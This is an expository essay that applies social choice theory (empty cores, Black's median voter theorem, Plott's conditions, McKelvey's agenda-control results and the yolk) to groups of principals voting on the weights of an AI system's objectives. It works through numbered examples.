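# Nakamura Numbers and Empty Cores: Voting on AI Objectives with Many Dimensions

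## AI objectives as points in a space, and the voting terms needed

When several people or organisations vote on what an AI system should aim at, there may be no stable choice, because whatever they choose, some group large enough to change it would prefer something else. This is an old problem in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into one decision. Economists and political scientists worked out most of it with committees and legislatures in mind. Whether a stable choice exists depends on the voting rule and on how many quantities the group must settle at once. Majority voting works well with one quantity but usually fails with two. A stricter rule guarantees stability only up to some number of quantities, which depends on the rule.

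Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that AI developers need social choice theory because the people who give feedback on a model disagree and somebody has to combine their answers. Votes on AI objectives are still mostly hypothetical. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that training objectives involve trade-offs between goals such as accuracy, safety, fairness and cost, and that a small number of decision-makers currently tends to settle them.

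### Objectives as vectors

An objective vector is a list of numbers that fixes an AI system's objectives. Often the numbers are weights. Developers who want a language model to be good at several things can train one reward model for each (a program that scores a response on a single quality) and add up the scores. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, write the combined score of a response *y* to a prompt *x* as

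*r*(*x*, *y*) = *w*₁*r*₁(*x*, *y*) + *w*₂*r*₂(*x*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ(*x*, *y*),

where the *k* weights are non-negative and sum to one. Further training then pushes the model towards responses with a high combined score.

Suppose an AI is trained on three goals: helpfulness, caution and privacy. A user asks it about mixing two medicines. A frank answer scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.4 on caution, a guarded one scores 0.5 and 0.9, and both score 0.8 on privacy. With weights of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the frank answer totals 0.73 and the guarded one 0.68. Swapping the first two weights changes the totals to 0.63 and 0.76, so training then favours the guarded answer.

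Because the weights sum to 100 per cent, any two of them determine the third. The possible vectors form a triangle, with a corner for each goal and the evenly balanced vector in the middle. Three goals therefore give two dimensions, and in general *k* weights that sum to 100 per cent give *k* − 1 dimensions.

Dimension here means the number of components that can vary independently, which may be very different from the number of goals. A council that chose separate weights on three goals for each of ten kinds of request would be voting in 20 dimensions. (Liu and colleagues train a small network to pick the weights for every prompt, though nobody votes on them.) The number of dimensions can also be lower than it first appears. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (2026) starts from the problem that training a model to refuse harmful requests also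 makes it refuse some harmless ones. A group that sets one ceiling for harmful replies and another for needless refusals has two numbers to choose. But if the developer can only trade one error against the other along a single curve, the group is choosing a position on that curve, which is one dimension.

The number of dimensions can also be much larger. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, study rewards that are vectors in the space a model uses to represent its responses. Multiplying such a vector by a positive number doesn't change how it ranks responses, so only its direction matters. This removes one dimension from what may be thousands.

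### Principals and their preferences

A principal is a person or body with a say in what the objectives should be, such as a regulator or a panel of users. Bachmann and colleagues leave the company that controls the system out of their set of stakeholders because it makes the final decision anyway. A company with only one vote among several would be a principal like the rest. Ethical principles can also be treated as voters that rank a model's outputs, as Conitzer and colleagues suggest and as Hollender and Kraiczy do in their model. The definitions below apply unchanged to such voters.

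Each principal has an ideal point, the objective vector they like best. These points differ between principals. For example, a regulator might want harmful replies capped at 0.3 per cent, the figure in an example from *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries*, while a customer who asks harmless but odd-sounding questions might care more about not being refused.

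The simplest assumption about how principals rank vectors other than their ideal point is that their preferences are Euclidean, meaning that a principal prefers whichever of two vectors is closer to the ideal point. In two dimensions, each set of vectors that a principal finds equally good is then a circle around the ideal point. A weaker assumption is that preferences are convex, meaning that if a principal likes two vectors at least as well as a third, they also like every weighted average of the two at least as well as the third.

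Real principals may not fit either description. Distance depends on the units, and a reward model's scale is fairly arbitrary. People also care about what a system does, and a small change in weights could change its behaviour a lot or hardly at all. Preferences over different goals can also interact. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* gives the example of a very helpful response that cannot avoid some risk of harm. Such interactions stretch and tilt the circles into ellipses, which are still convex. Convexity fails for a principal who would accept strict privacy or none, but nothing in between.

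How much the assumption of Euclidean preferences matters depends on the theorem. In the survey *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, Miller (2014) proves the one-dimensional results under a weaker assumption, and several of the results for more dimensions need only a slightly strengthened form of convexity. Euclidean preferences are useful mostly because they make the diagrams easy to draw.

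### Winning coalitions, the core and cycles

A winning coalition is a group of principals who can replace the current choice if they all agree. Under a quota rule, any *q* of the *n* principals form a winning coalition. For a simple majority of five principals, *q* = 3. Miller considers only quotas above half. With a lower quota, two groups with no members in common could keep overturning each other's choices.

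A vector *x* beats a vector *y* if every member of some winning coalition prefers *x* to *y*. Under a quota rule, this means at least *q* principals prefer *x*. The core is the set of vectors that nothing beats. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a pairwise majority vote. Under a high quota, a vector can be in the core because too few principals prefer any one alternative to it, even if it can't beat those alternatives itself. *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations* (2026) recounts that, with simple majority rule and an odd number of voters, a nonempty core contains, under quite general conditions, a single point, which is the Condorcet winner.

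Raising the quota makes it harder for one outcome to beat another, so the core grows, while lowering it shrinks the core, perhaps to nothing. Miller sees problems with both extremes. If the core is empty, then for every outcome some group has both the power and the wish to replace it. If the core is very large, the outcome stays the same even when preferences change, which can lead to gridlock. The best case is a small core, ideally one point.

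The required quota depends on the number of dimensions, and the general tool for finding it is the Nakamura number, the smallest number of winning coalitions with no member common to all. Kumabe and Mihara (2008), in *The Nakamura numbers for computable simple games*, describe its role both for voters choosing among alternatives and for rankings by several criteria. No published work seems to apply it to AI objectives by name, so the application here relies on general theorems about policy spaces.

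An empty core usually goes together with a majority cycle, in which each option loses to the next in a majority vote and the last loses to the first. Three voters and three options are enough for a cycle, and *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) works through the standard case with three raters. The same rankings can arise on the triangle of weights. The options here are *a* = (50, 30, 20), *b* = (30, 20, 50) and *c* = (20, 50, 30), with weights given as percentages for helpfulness, caution and privacy, in that order. Three principals with Euclidean preferences rank them as follows.

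| Principal | Ideal point | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (60, 20, 20) | *a* | *b* | *c* |
| 2 | (20, 20, 60) | *b* | *c* | *a* |
| 3 | (20, 60, 20) | *c* | *a* | *b* |

Each principal's first choice lies about 14 points from their ideal, the second about 42 and the third about 51. Principals 1 and 3 prefer *a* to *b*, principals 1 and 2 prefer *b* to *c*, and principals 2 and 3 prefer *c* to *a*. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, which creates a cycle even though each principal's own ranking is consistent. A cycle among three options doesn't prove that the core of the whole triangle is empty, since some fourth vector might be unbeaten.

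### One dimension: Black's median voter theorem

Without privacy, the weights on caution and helpfulness add up to 100 per cent, so the triangle becomes a line running from 0 to 100 per cent caution. Five principals have ideal points at 10, 25, 40, 70 and 90, and they vote by simple majority. Their preferences need only be single-peaked, meaning that of two points on the same side of the ideal point, a principal prefers the closer one. The Scottish economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that the middle ideal point, here 40, is then the Condorcet winner and the only point in the core.

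Against any rival above 40, such as 55, the principals at 10, 25 and 40 give 40 three of the five votes. The principals at 10 and 25 prefer 40 because both points lie above their ideal points and 40 is closer. The principal at 40 prefers 40 to everything else. Against any rival below 40, the principals at 40, 70 and 90 vote for 40 by the same argument. So 40 beats every other point, and no other point can be in the core.

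Cycles cannot occur on the line either, because with Euclidean preferences the majority always prefers whichever of two points is closer to 40, as the median principal does. The core widens to the points from 25 to 70 under a four-of-five quota, and to those from 10 to 90 under unanimity.

A voter also can't pull the median closer to their own position by exaggerating. If the principal at 90 claims to want 100, the outcome stays at 40. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two evaluators rate a response 6 and a third thinks it deserves a 3. By reporting 0, the third can lower the average from 5 to 4, closer to 3, but the median stays at 6. Bachmann and colleagues recommend median-based procedures for choosing numerical thresholds, partly for this reason. They also report that they know of no prior work on choosing the metrics and their thresholds together.

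Black's argument depends on every rival lying either above or below 40, with a fixed majority opposed to moving in each direction. On the triangle, rivals lie in all directions, and a different majority may want to move in each. Taking the median of each weight separately doesn't solve this. In the table above, the median weights are 20 for helpfulness, 20 for caution and 20 for privacy, which add up to 60 and so don't give a point on the triangle. Majority rule still has a core in two dimensions if the ideal points balance around one of them in the way the economist Charles Plott described in 1967, but this rarely happens.

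### When an empty core matters

An empty core causes harm through the voting procedure, most clearly when the group can vote again on an objective. Each new vote can then produce a new winner even though no one's preferences have changed, and a developer would be retraining a model to follow a decision that the next meeting could reverse.

Revisable objectives of this kind already exist in writing. Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models and calls it "the final authority on how we want Claude to be and to behave". According to Lawfare, such documents measurably affect how models perform, and the public should expect some form of regulation of them before long. Principals outside the company would then have a say, and they could revise the text again whenever they had the votes.

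The order of votes can matter just as much, even within one meeting. Suppose the three principals in the table vote on two options and then put the winner against the remaining one. If they start with *a* and *b*, *a* wins and then loses to *c*. Starting with *b* and *c* ends in *a*, and starting with *c* and *a* ends in *b*. The option left until last always wins, so whoever sets the order picks the result. The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that when the core of a whole space is empty, a suitable series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations* proves that when the core is a single point in the interior of the space, a suitable series of votes can reach it from anywhere.

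An empty core causes no instability if the group votes once and nobody can reopen the matter, but the choice can still be arbitrary. Conitzer and colleagues construct an example with 23 voters whose majorities form a cycle over *A*, *B* and *C*, and three respectable counting methods each produce a different winner. Borda count, which awards points by rank, elects *C*. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, elects *A*. Ranked pairs, which discards the narrowest majority in the cycle, elects *B*.

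Elections recur, so a group that loses out this way normally gets another chance. If the 23 voters had used instant runoff to fix an AI's objective permanently, 15 of them would have preferred *C* to the result, with no later vote in which to say so. This may be one place where lessons from politics transfer badly. The forum post *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* raises that worry in general terms when it applies Condorcet's criterion to what an AI should aim at.

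## Three or five principals voting by majority on two objectives

Suppose three principals choose two settings of an AI system by simple majority, so any two of them can change the settings. The first setting is how cautious the system is, and the second is how far it defers to the user. Each runs from −20 to 20 and is currently 0. Principal A, perhaps the company that runs the system, is happy with the current settings, so its ideal point is (0, 0). Principal B, a regulator, wants more caution and has its ideal point at (6, 0). Principal C, a panel of users, wants more deference and has its ideal point at (0, 6). All three have Euclidean preferences.

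### Why every setting loses

The obvious compromise, the average (2, 2) of the three ideal points, loses to (2, 0). Moving to (2, 0) cuts A's distance from 2.83 to 2 and B's from 4.47 to 4, so A and B outvote C.

The same objection applies to any setting off the line through A and B, which is the horizontal axis. Moving to the nearest point on that line removes the perpendicular distance, which brings the setting closer to both A and B. Likewise, A and C will replace any setting off the vertical axis, and B and C will replace any setting off the line where caution and deference add up to 6. A setting in the core would have to lie on all three lines, but the axes cross only at (0, 0), which is not on the third line, so the core is empty. B and C, for example, prefer (3, 3) to (0, 0), because it is 4.24 from each of them instead of 6.

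The three principals who voted on weights for helpfulness, caution and privacy are in the same position. Each one's ideal point puts 60 per cent on a different goal and 20 per cent on each of the other two. Every possible set of weights has at least one weight above 20 per cent. Two of the three principals would prefer to lower that weight to 20 per cent and divide the amount removed equally between the other two goals, so their cycle didn't depend on which three options they voted on.

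Majority votes among A, B and C can also cycle. The compromise (2, 2) loses to (2, 0). B and C then vote for (4, 2) over (2, 0), and A and C vote for (2, 2) over (4, 2). Longer chains of votes can lead outside the triangle.

Three principals have a core only if one ideal point lies on the straight line between the other two. If A wanted (3, 3), A would be the median voter on the line from B to C, and (3, 3) would beat every alternative. That could happen if all three principals saw caution and deference as a single trade-off and disagreed only about where to strike it. If A wanted (2.9, 2.9), the core would be empty again.

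### Median lines and Plott's conditions

The lines through the sides of the triangle are median lines, which have no more than half of the ideal points on either side. Miller shows that with an odd number of principals, every point off a median line loses to the nearest point on it. The principals on the line or beyond it all gain from the move, and they are a majority because fewer than half can be on the losing point's side. A setting is therefore in the core exactly when every median line passes through it. A core setting must also be some principal's ideal point. Infinitely many median lines pass through it, and each contains an ideal point. Since there are only finitely many ideal points, two of these lines must share one, and the only point they share is the core setting.

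Plott's 1967 conditions express this balance for preferences of a more general shape. (Miller notes that Duncan Black and R. A. Newing had anticipated the result in 1951.) Each principal has a utility function *U*, which assigns higher numbers to settings the principal likes better. Its gradient at a point, written ∇*U*, is an arrow in the direction in which utility rises fastest. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, list three assumptions behind the theorem: the utility functions have gradients, the number of voters is finite, and at most one voter has an ideal point at the candidate setting *x*\*. For an odd number of voters, small moves away from *x*\* then fail to win a majority if and only if one voter's ideal point is *x*\* and the others pair off so that, for the two voters *a* and *b* in each pair,

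∇*U*ₐ(*x*\*) = −*k* ∇*U*ᵦ(*x*\*) for some *k* > 0.

This means the two arrows point in exactly opposite directions. For a broad class of utility functions, including Euclidean ones, a setting that no small change can defeat in a majority vote cannot be defeated by a large change either. McKelvey and colleagues credit this result to a 1973 paper by J. L. Sloss.

With Euclidean preferences, each principal's arrow points straight at their ideal point. The conditions then require one ideal point to be at *x*\* and the rest to form pairs, with the two points in each pair on opposite sides of *x*\* along a straight line through it. Only directions from *x*\* matter, so an ideal point one unit to the left can balance one that is 20 units to the right.

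Balance is enough because any move from *x*\* takes the setting further from at least one member of each pair. So at most half of the paired principals support the move, and the principal at *x*\* opposes it.

Rotating a line about *x*\* shows why this condition is necessary. The paired principals must always split evenly between the line's two sides, because otherwise a majority on one side would want to move in that direction. When one end of the line passes an ideal point, that principal changes sides. The split stays even only if the other end passes another ideal point at the same moment, so that point must lie directly opposite the first across *x*\*.

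### Five principals, one of whom moves

Five principals with ideal points (0, 0), (5, 0), (−5, 0), (0, 5) and (0, −5) satisfy Plott's conditions. The core contains only the setting (0, 0), which beats every other setting by at least three votes to two.

If the fourth principal decides that slightly more caution would be good and moves from (0, 5) to (1, 5), while the others keep their preferences, (0.1, −0.01) now defeats (0, 0).

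| Ideal point | Distance from (0, 0) | Distance from (0.1, −0.01) | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.100 | (0, 0) |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 4.900 | (0.1, −0.01) |
| (−5, 0) | 5 | 5.100 | (0, 0) |
| (1, 5) | 5.099 | 5.090 | (0.1, −0.01) |
| (0, −5) | 5 | 4.991 | (0.1, −0.01) |

If the fourth principal had not moved, that principal's distance would have risen from 5 to 5.011, and the rival would have lost by three votes to two.

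The line from (1, 5) to (0, −5) is still a median line, but it now misses (0, 0) by about half a unit. No other setting is in the core, because a core setting would have to be an ideal point, and the other four ideal points are the outer corners of the group, where each loses to a setting slightly further in. A core would exist again if the first principal's ideal point moved to (0.5, 0), where the line from (1, 5) to (0, −5) crosses the line from (−5, 0) to (5, 0).

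Any sideways move by the fourth principal, however small, has this effect. Moving up or down the vertical axis, such as to (0, 1) or (0, 20), does not, because the fourth principal would still be directly opposite the fifth.

Moving one ideal point slightly lets only nearby settings beat (0, 0). After the change to (1, 5), every setting that beats (0, 0) lies within one unit of it, on dials that are 40 units long. A change to (0.001, 5) would also empty the core, but the settings that beat (0, 0) would then lie within about 0.001 of it. Miller generalizes this with the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. Its radius is zero under perfect balance and grows gradually as the ideal points move away from balance. So the core vanishes abruptly, but (0, 0) only gradually becomes a bad prediction of where one or two votes will end. A long enough chain of votes can still end far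 from (0, 0).

This suggests making the dials coarser as a simple remedy for near-balance. If they took only whole numbers, (0, 0) would remain unbeaten after the fourth principal's change of mind, since every other whole-number setting is at least one unit away. Coarser dials would not help A, B and C, because every whole-number setting would still have a whole-number objection, such as (3, 3) against (0, 0).

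### How rare balance is

Suppose four principals have ideal points at the corners of a four-sided figure. A fifth creates a core only by landing on the exact spot where the diagonals cross. If the ideal points come from a smooth random distribution, the probability of hitting that one spot is zero. Tovey (2010), in *The Probability of Majority Rule Instability in the 2D Euclidean Model*, summarises the earlier work that settled this. A core has probability zero with an odd number of voters in two dimensions, and also in three or more dimensions, where an even number doesn't help. (The odd number here starts at three, and two voters always have a core, since either can block the other.)

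Committees with a stable majority choice are also rare in a topological sense. *A Note about the "Nowhere Denseness" of Societies Having an Equilibrium* (Rubinstein, 1979) describes them as nowhere dense, meaning that every region of possible committees, however small, contains a smaller region with no stable committees. A committee with a stable majority choice therefore has whole regions of unstable committees close by.

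Neither result rules out balance in a particular committee, because real ideal points are not independent random draws. Principals talk to and copy one another, and several may settle on the same published default. Plott's theorem assumes that at most one ideal point lies at *x*\*. As Miller recounts, James Enelow and Melvin Hinich showed in 1983 that when two or more voters have their ideal point at *x*\*, exact pairs are unnecessary, and it is enough that fewer than half of all the ideal points lie on each side of every line through *x*\*.

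In the five-principal case, suppose the fourth principal has moved to (1, 5) and the second, who wanted (5, 0), now joins the first at (0, 0). The other three ideal points, (−5, 0), (1, 5) and (0, −5), surround (0, 0), though not symmetrically. The two principals at (0, 0) oppose any move away from it, so a majority for a move would need all three of the others. No line through (0, 0) has all three on one side, so no move can win their votes, and (0, 0) is in the core. It would stay there if the fourth principal moved to any point with positive caution and positive deference. Two of five principals who agree on a middle position can thus keep it in the core without exact symmetry, even if the other three ideal points shift slightly.

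McKelvey and colleagues extend Plott's theorem to voters spread continuously over the space, as an approximation to a very large electorate. If no voter's ideal point is exactly at *x*\*, then *x*\* is unbeaten if and only if every wedge with its point at *x*\* holds the same share of ideal points as its mirror image through *x*\*. With Euclidean preferences, this condition is weaker than full symmetry, because the ideal points in one wedge may all be close to *x*\* and those in the opposite wedge far from it. The condition is still very demanding, and McKelvey and colleagues conclude that an equilibrium "would be a rare event".

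Their exception is again a group of voters who agree. In one of their examples, the voters' ideal points fill a disc evenly, and an off-centre point becomes unbeaten once enough extra voters share it as their ideal. Suppose the most lopsided line through that point leaves 55 of every 100 original voters on one side. Adding 10 extra voters per 100 is then enough, because 55 is exactly half of 110 and so not a majority.

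The shape of preferences can matter as much as the positions of the ideal points. Osborne (2025), in *Models in Political Economy*, contrasts Euclidean preferences with city-block preferences, under which a principal adds up the distances on the two dials. With two dials, no rival can then beat the setting that puts each dial at its median ideal value. For A, B and C that setting is (0, 0). B and C both preferred (3, 3) under Euclidean preferences, but now they are indifferent, because both settings are 6 away from each of them. Plott's theorem doesn't cover this case, because city-block utility has kinks where the gradient does not exist.

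This exception is fragile, though, because it requires B to treat a step on one dial as worth exactly one step on the other, however far the setting already is from B's ideal on each. If B and C minded large gaps slightly more than in proportion, for instance by raising each gap to the power 1.1 before adding, each would have a total of 6.7 for (3, 3) and 7.2 for (0, 0). They would then vote for (3, 3), and (0, 0) would leave the core.

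*Equilibrium under α-Majority Voting* (Slutsky, 1979) gives the counterpart of Plott's gradient conditions for other majority thresholds. Under higher quotas, a core can survive small changes in what the principals want.

### Even numbers of principals

If the first of the five principals leaves, four remain, with ideal points (5, 0), (−5, 0), (0, 5) and (0, −5). A majority is now three votes out of four, or 75 per cent, up from 60 per cent. The core is still (0, 0), but it is much less fragile. When the fourth principal moves to (1, 5), the core shifts to (0.5, 0), where the lines joining opposite ideal points now cross. Miller shows that four principals in the plane always have a core. If their ideal points form a four-sided figure, the core is the point where the diagonals cross. If one ideal point lies inside the triangle made by the others, the core is that ideal point.

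With six or more principals, a core is possible but not guaranteed. For example, if one principal is at the centre of a regular pentagon and five are at its corners, any line through the centre has at most three of them on one side. A majority of six is four, so the centre is unbeaten, and it remains so after small changes in their positions. Tovey shows that if the ideal points of 2*m* voters are drawn independently from the same distribution, and that distribution gives every line zero probability, the chance of a core is at most about 2 × *m*!/*m*ᵐ. This bound is 44 per cent for six voters, 19 per cent for eight and 3 per cent for twelve. Large even-numbered committees are thus hardly more likely to have a core than odd ones.

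With an even number of principals, a setting can also be in the core without being a Condorcet winner. In the four-principal case, the principals at (5, 0) and (0, 5) prefer (1, 1) to (0, 0), the other two prefer (0, 0), and neither setting gets three votes. Nothing beats (0, 0), so it is in the core, but it cannot replace (1, 1) if the group already has (1, 1).

Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2024), in *How sensitive are the results in voting theory*, prove that when the number of voters is even and the core is a single point inside the space, that point is never a Condorcet winner if at most one voter has it as an ideal point. If two or more voters share it, the point may or may not be a Condorcet winner. For example, if two of four principals want (0, 0) and the others want (5, 0) and (−5, 0), then (0, 0) beats every other point. If the others instead want (5, 0) and (0, 5), then (0, 0)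 ties with (1, 1). Bhattacharya and Ciardiello also point to well-known works whose statements about cores overlook this difference between odd and even numbers of voters.

So a group with an even number of principals can have a stable setting that it cannot adopt in one vote. *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations* (September 2026), by the same two economists, proves that a finite chain of votes will still reach it. The theorem assumes an even number of voters, at least four, with Euclidean preferences and distinct ideal points, no three on a line, and a single core point inside the space that is nobody's ideal.

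In the four-principal case, the chain from (1, 1) takes two votes. In the first, (1, 0) beats (1, 1) by three to one, because the principals at (5, 0), (−5, 0) and (0, −5) are all closer to (1, 0). In the second, (0, 0) beats (1, 0) by three to one, with only the principal at (5, 0) voting against it.

In the general proof, the ideal points still pair off on lines through the core. Reflecting the current setting across one pair's line gives a second point, and every point strictly between the two beats the current setting. Both members of that pair gain from the move. So does at least one member of every other pair, because the members of each pair lie either on opposite sides of the line or both on it. With 2*m* principals, the move therefore gets at least *m* + 1 votes.

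When two of the lines cross at right angles, as they do here, a move to one line followed by a move along it reaches the core. Otherwise, the chain zigzags between two of the lines until it is close to the core, then circles the core by repeated near-reflections. The settings that the core cannot beat form separate petals that touch only at the core. The circling path eventually passes from one petal to another, and in the gap between them the core wins a direct vote.

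The theorem shows that a route exists, but someone still has to propose the steps. It also assumes sincere voting, in which principals compare only the two settings in front of them. In the example, the first vote brings the setting slightly closer to the principal at (5, 0), from a distance of 4.12 to 4, but the second moves it 5 away. If that principal foresaw the second vote, they would refuse the first change, which would then tie at two votes each, and the setting would stay at (1, 1). The same goes for the principal at (0, 5) on the route through (0, 1). Every change from (1, 1) needs the support of at least one of these two, so if both look ahead, they can keep the group from reaching its only stable setting.

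## An agenda setter who moves the objective by a chain of majority votes

Suppose the three principals without a core, A at (0, 0), B at (6, 0) and C at (0, 6), appoint a separate office as agenda setter. The first number is still caution and the second deference, and any two principals can change the settings. The office has no vote, but it writes every proposal, chooses the order and decides when voting ends. The current settings are the average of the principals' ideal points, (2, 2). The office's ideal point is (2, −14), which is far less deference to users than any principal wants. Five majority votes can move the settings almost exactly to that point.

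### Five votes

Each proposal reflects the current settings across one side of triangle ABC but stops slightly short of the mirror image. The exact mirror image across line AB is as far from A and B as the current settings are, so both voters would be indifferent. Stopping short puts the proposal slightly closer to both, so both vote for it, and two votes are enough. The table gives the exact mirror images.

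| Settings | Mirror line | Supporters | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | (start) | | 2.83 | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| (2, −2) | AB | A and B | 2.83 | 4.47 | 8.25 |
| (8, 4) | BC | B and C | 8.94 | 4.47 | 8.25 |
| (−8, 4) | AC | A and C | 8.94 | 14.56 | 8.25 |
| (2, 14) | BC | B and C | 14.14 | 14.56 | 8.25 |
| (2, −14) | AB | A and B | 14.14 | 14.56 | 20.10 |

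If the office stops 0.1 short on every dial it moves, the settings go from (2, 2) to (2, −1.9), (7.8, 3.9), (−7.7, 3.9), (2, 13.6) and finally (2, −13.5). In the first vote, A's distance falls from 2.83 to 2.76 and B's from 4.47 to 4.43, while C's rises from 4.47 to 8.15. Across the five votes, no supporter gains more than 0.14, and the principal who votes against loses between 3.7 and 11.7. Under majority rule, only the number of principals who gain matters, so the office can win each vote by giving two principals a small gain and the third a large loss.

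Every principal is on the losing side at least once, and by the end all three are much worse off than at the start. A's distance rises from 2.83 to 13.65, B's from 4.47 to 14.08 and C's from 4.47 to 19.60. All three would vote to go back to (2, 2), so a single proposal would undo the whole chain. The agenda setter's power therefore depends on being able to stop the voting before anyone else can make a proposal.

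### McKelvey's theorems

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that if the core is empty, an agenda setter can move the objective from any point to any other by a finite chain of majority votes. He assumed simple majority rule, Euclidean preferences, sincere voting and an unbounded space of two or more dimensions.

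McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, replaced Euclidean preferences with much weaker assumptions. Each voter needs a continuous utility function, and no two voters' preferences may coincide even within a small region. A chain then links almost any two points, and it can end at a point that every voter likes less than the start, as in the example. The result also covers voting rules other than majority rule, provided that one side always wins when the voters split into two camps. McKelvey found that cycles can fail to cover the whole space only if the boundary of the region they do cover meets extremely restrictive conditions. Matthews (1978) reached a similar conclusion for majority rule in spaces of more than three dimensions.

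A modern argument for the theorem uses the yolk, the smallest circle that meets every median line (or, in more dimensions, the smallest ball that meets every median hyperplane). With three principals, the median lines are the lines that pass through a corner of the triangle and either cross its interior or run along a side. The triangle's inscribed circle touches all three sides. Every other median line runs between the two sides that meet at its corner, so it must cross the circle too. No smaller circle can touch all three sides, so the inscribed circle is the yolk.

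The radius of a right triangle's inscribed circle is the sum of the two shorter sides minus the longest side, all divided by two. Here that is (6 + 6 − 8.49)/2, or about 1.76. The centre is that distance from each axis, at about (1.76, 1.76).

The sides were enough to find the yolk here, but *On the Approximability of the Yolk in the Spatial Model of Voting* (2024) shows that with more principals, using only the median lines that pass through two or more ideal points can give a poor approximation.

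### The two-radius bound

A winning proposal can be at most two yolk radii further from the yolk's centre than the point it beats. In *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) credit this bound to a 1984 paper by John Ferejohn, McKelvey and Edward Packel. The bound has a short proof when the number of voters is odd.

Suppose *y* beats *x*, and let *c* be the centre of the yolk and *r* its radius. Let the halfway line be the perpendicular bisector of the segment from *x* to *y*. Most ideal points are on *y*'s side of it, so the median line parallel to it is also on *y*'s side. Since the yolk touches that median line, *c* can be at most *r* beyond the halfway line on *x*'s side. If *c* is on *y*'s side, it is closer to *y* than to *x*, so the bound holds.

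Otherwise, reflecting everything in the halfway line sends *x* to *y* and *c* to a point *c*′ at most 2*r* from *c*. The distance from *y* to *c*′ equals the distance *d* from *x* to *c*, so *y* is at most *d* + 2*r* from *c*. Therefore *x* beats every point more than 2*r* further from the centre than *x* is.

Whenever the core is empty, every point loses to some point further from the yolk's centre *c*. At least three median lines are tangent to the yolk, and they surround *c*. For any point *x*, at least one of these lines has *x* and *c* on the same side and is at least as far from *x* as from *c*. The mirror image of *x* in that line is further from *c* than *x* is, and a point just short of the mirror image beats *x*. Each such step adds at least about 4*r*² to the squared distance from *c*, where *r* is the yolk's radius, so the chain can go arbitrarily far.

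McKelvey's theorem follows from these two facts. To get from *x* to a target *z*, the agenda setter moves outward until the current point is more than 2*r* further from the centre than *z* is, and then *z* beats it in one vote. Since this works for any *z*, the chain can end anywhere, including where it began.

### Dials with limits

The argument needs room beyond the target, but the dials in the example stop at −20 and 20. The setting (−20, −20) is as far from each of the three principals' ideal points as the dials allow, so none of them would vote for it over any other setting, and no chain can end there. No chain can end at (20, −20) or (−20, 20) either, because each of these corners is as far as possible from two principals' ideal points.

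An agenda setter faces similar limits when the weights must sum to 100 per cent. In the earlier case, three principals each put 60 per cent on a different goal. Putting all the weight on one goal is the worst possible outcome for two of them, or ties for worst, so an agenda setter could never use majority votes to put all the weight on helpfulness.

Limits like these rule out the most extreme objectives and little else. All five votes in the chain above fit comfortably within the dials.

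### How many votes a long journey needs

The bound also gives a minimum number of votes, because *k* votes can move the settings at most 2*kr* further from the yolk's centre. For A, B and C, 2*r* is about 3.51. The settings in the table are 0.34, 3.77, 6.63, 10.01, 12.25 and 15.76 from the centre, and the last increase is within a thousandth of the maximum. Going from 0.34 to 15.76 requires at least five votes, so the office's route was as short as possible.

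The chain of votes is much longer when the ideal points are closer to balance. For example, the five principals had a core at (0, 0) until the fourth moved from (0, 5) to (1, 5). After that move, their yolk has a radius of about 0.25, and getting from (0, 0) to (2, −14) would take at least 28 votes. If the fourth had moved only to (0.001, 5), it would take more than 28,000. McKelvey's theorem applies equally to both cases because both have an empty core.

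These figures are minimums, and the true number of votes can be higher. Feld and colleagues give an example with three ideal points at the corners of an equilateral triangle and the current settings at the yolk's centre. The bound would allow an outcome a little under 4*r* away after two votes, but reaching it takes at least three.

Moving inward is easier. Feld and colleagues show that an agenda setter can reach any point closer to the centre than the current one in at most two votes. *Disenfranchisement in Spatial Voting Games* (2026) uses the yolk's centre to summarise where the outcomes of majority voting fall, though it adds that no such summary can be perfect.

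### What the agenda setter needs

Political scientists disagreed about how worrying the theorems were. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, described some colleagues who feared that "anything can happen" left nothing for a science of politics to explain, and others who treated the theorems as practical advice for committee chairs. Fiorina and Shepsle thought the alarm was exaggerated. They counted Plott and Levine (1978) among the advisers. Plott and Levine belonged to a large flying club that was about to vote on which aircraft to own. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, they concluded that control of the agenda alone can sometimes determine a group's decision, but they did not yet know in how wide a range of circumstances this was true.

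Feld and colleagues argue that an agenda setter can move the objective this way only under narrow conditions. The agenda setter has to know every voter's preferences, and the voters have to act on tiny differences. If A and B both ignored any gain smaller than 0.2, every proposal in the chain would fail as drafted, and offering them larger gains would make each step shorter. There must also be enough rounds of voting, and the voters must not look ahead. McKelvey had recognised most of these conditions in 1976 without exploring them.

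The result depends heavily on the order of voting. Parliaments in the English-speaking world normally put the status quo into the last vote. The final proposal then has to beat (2, 2) directly, so the best the office can get is just short of (2, −2), however many votes come before. That outcome is still 12 units from the office's ideal point.

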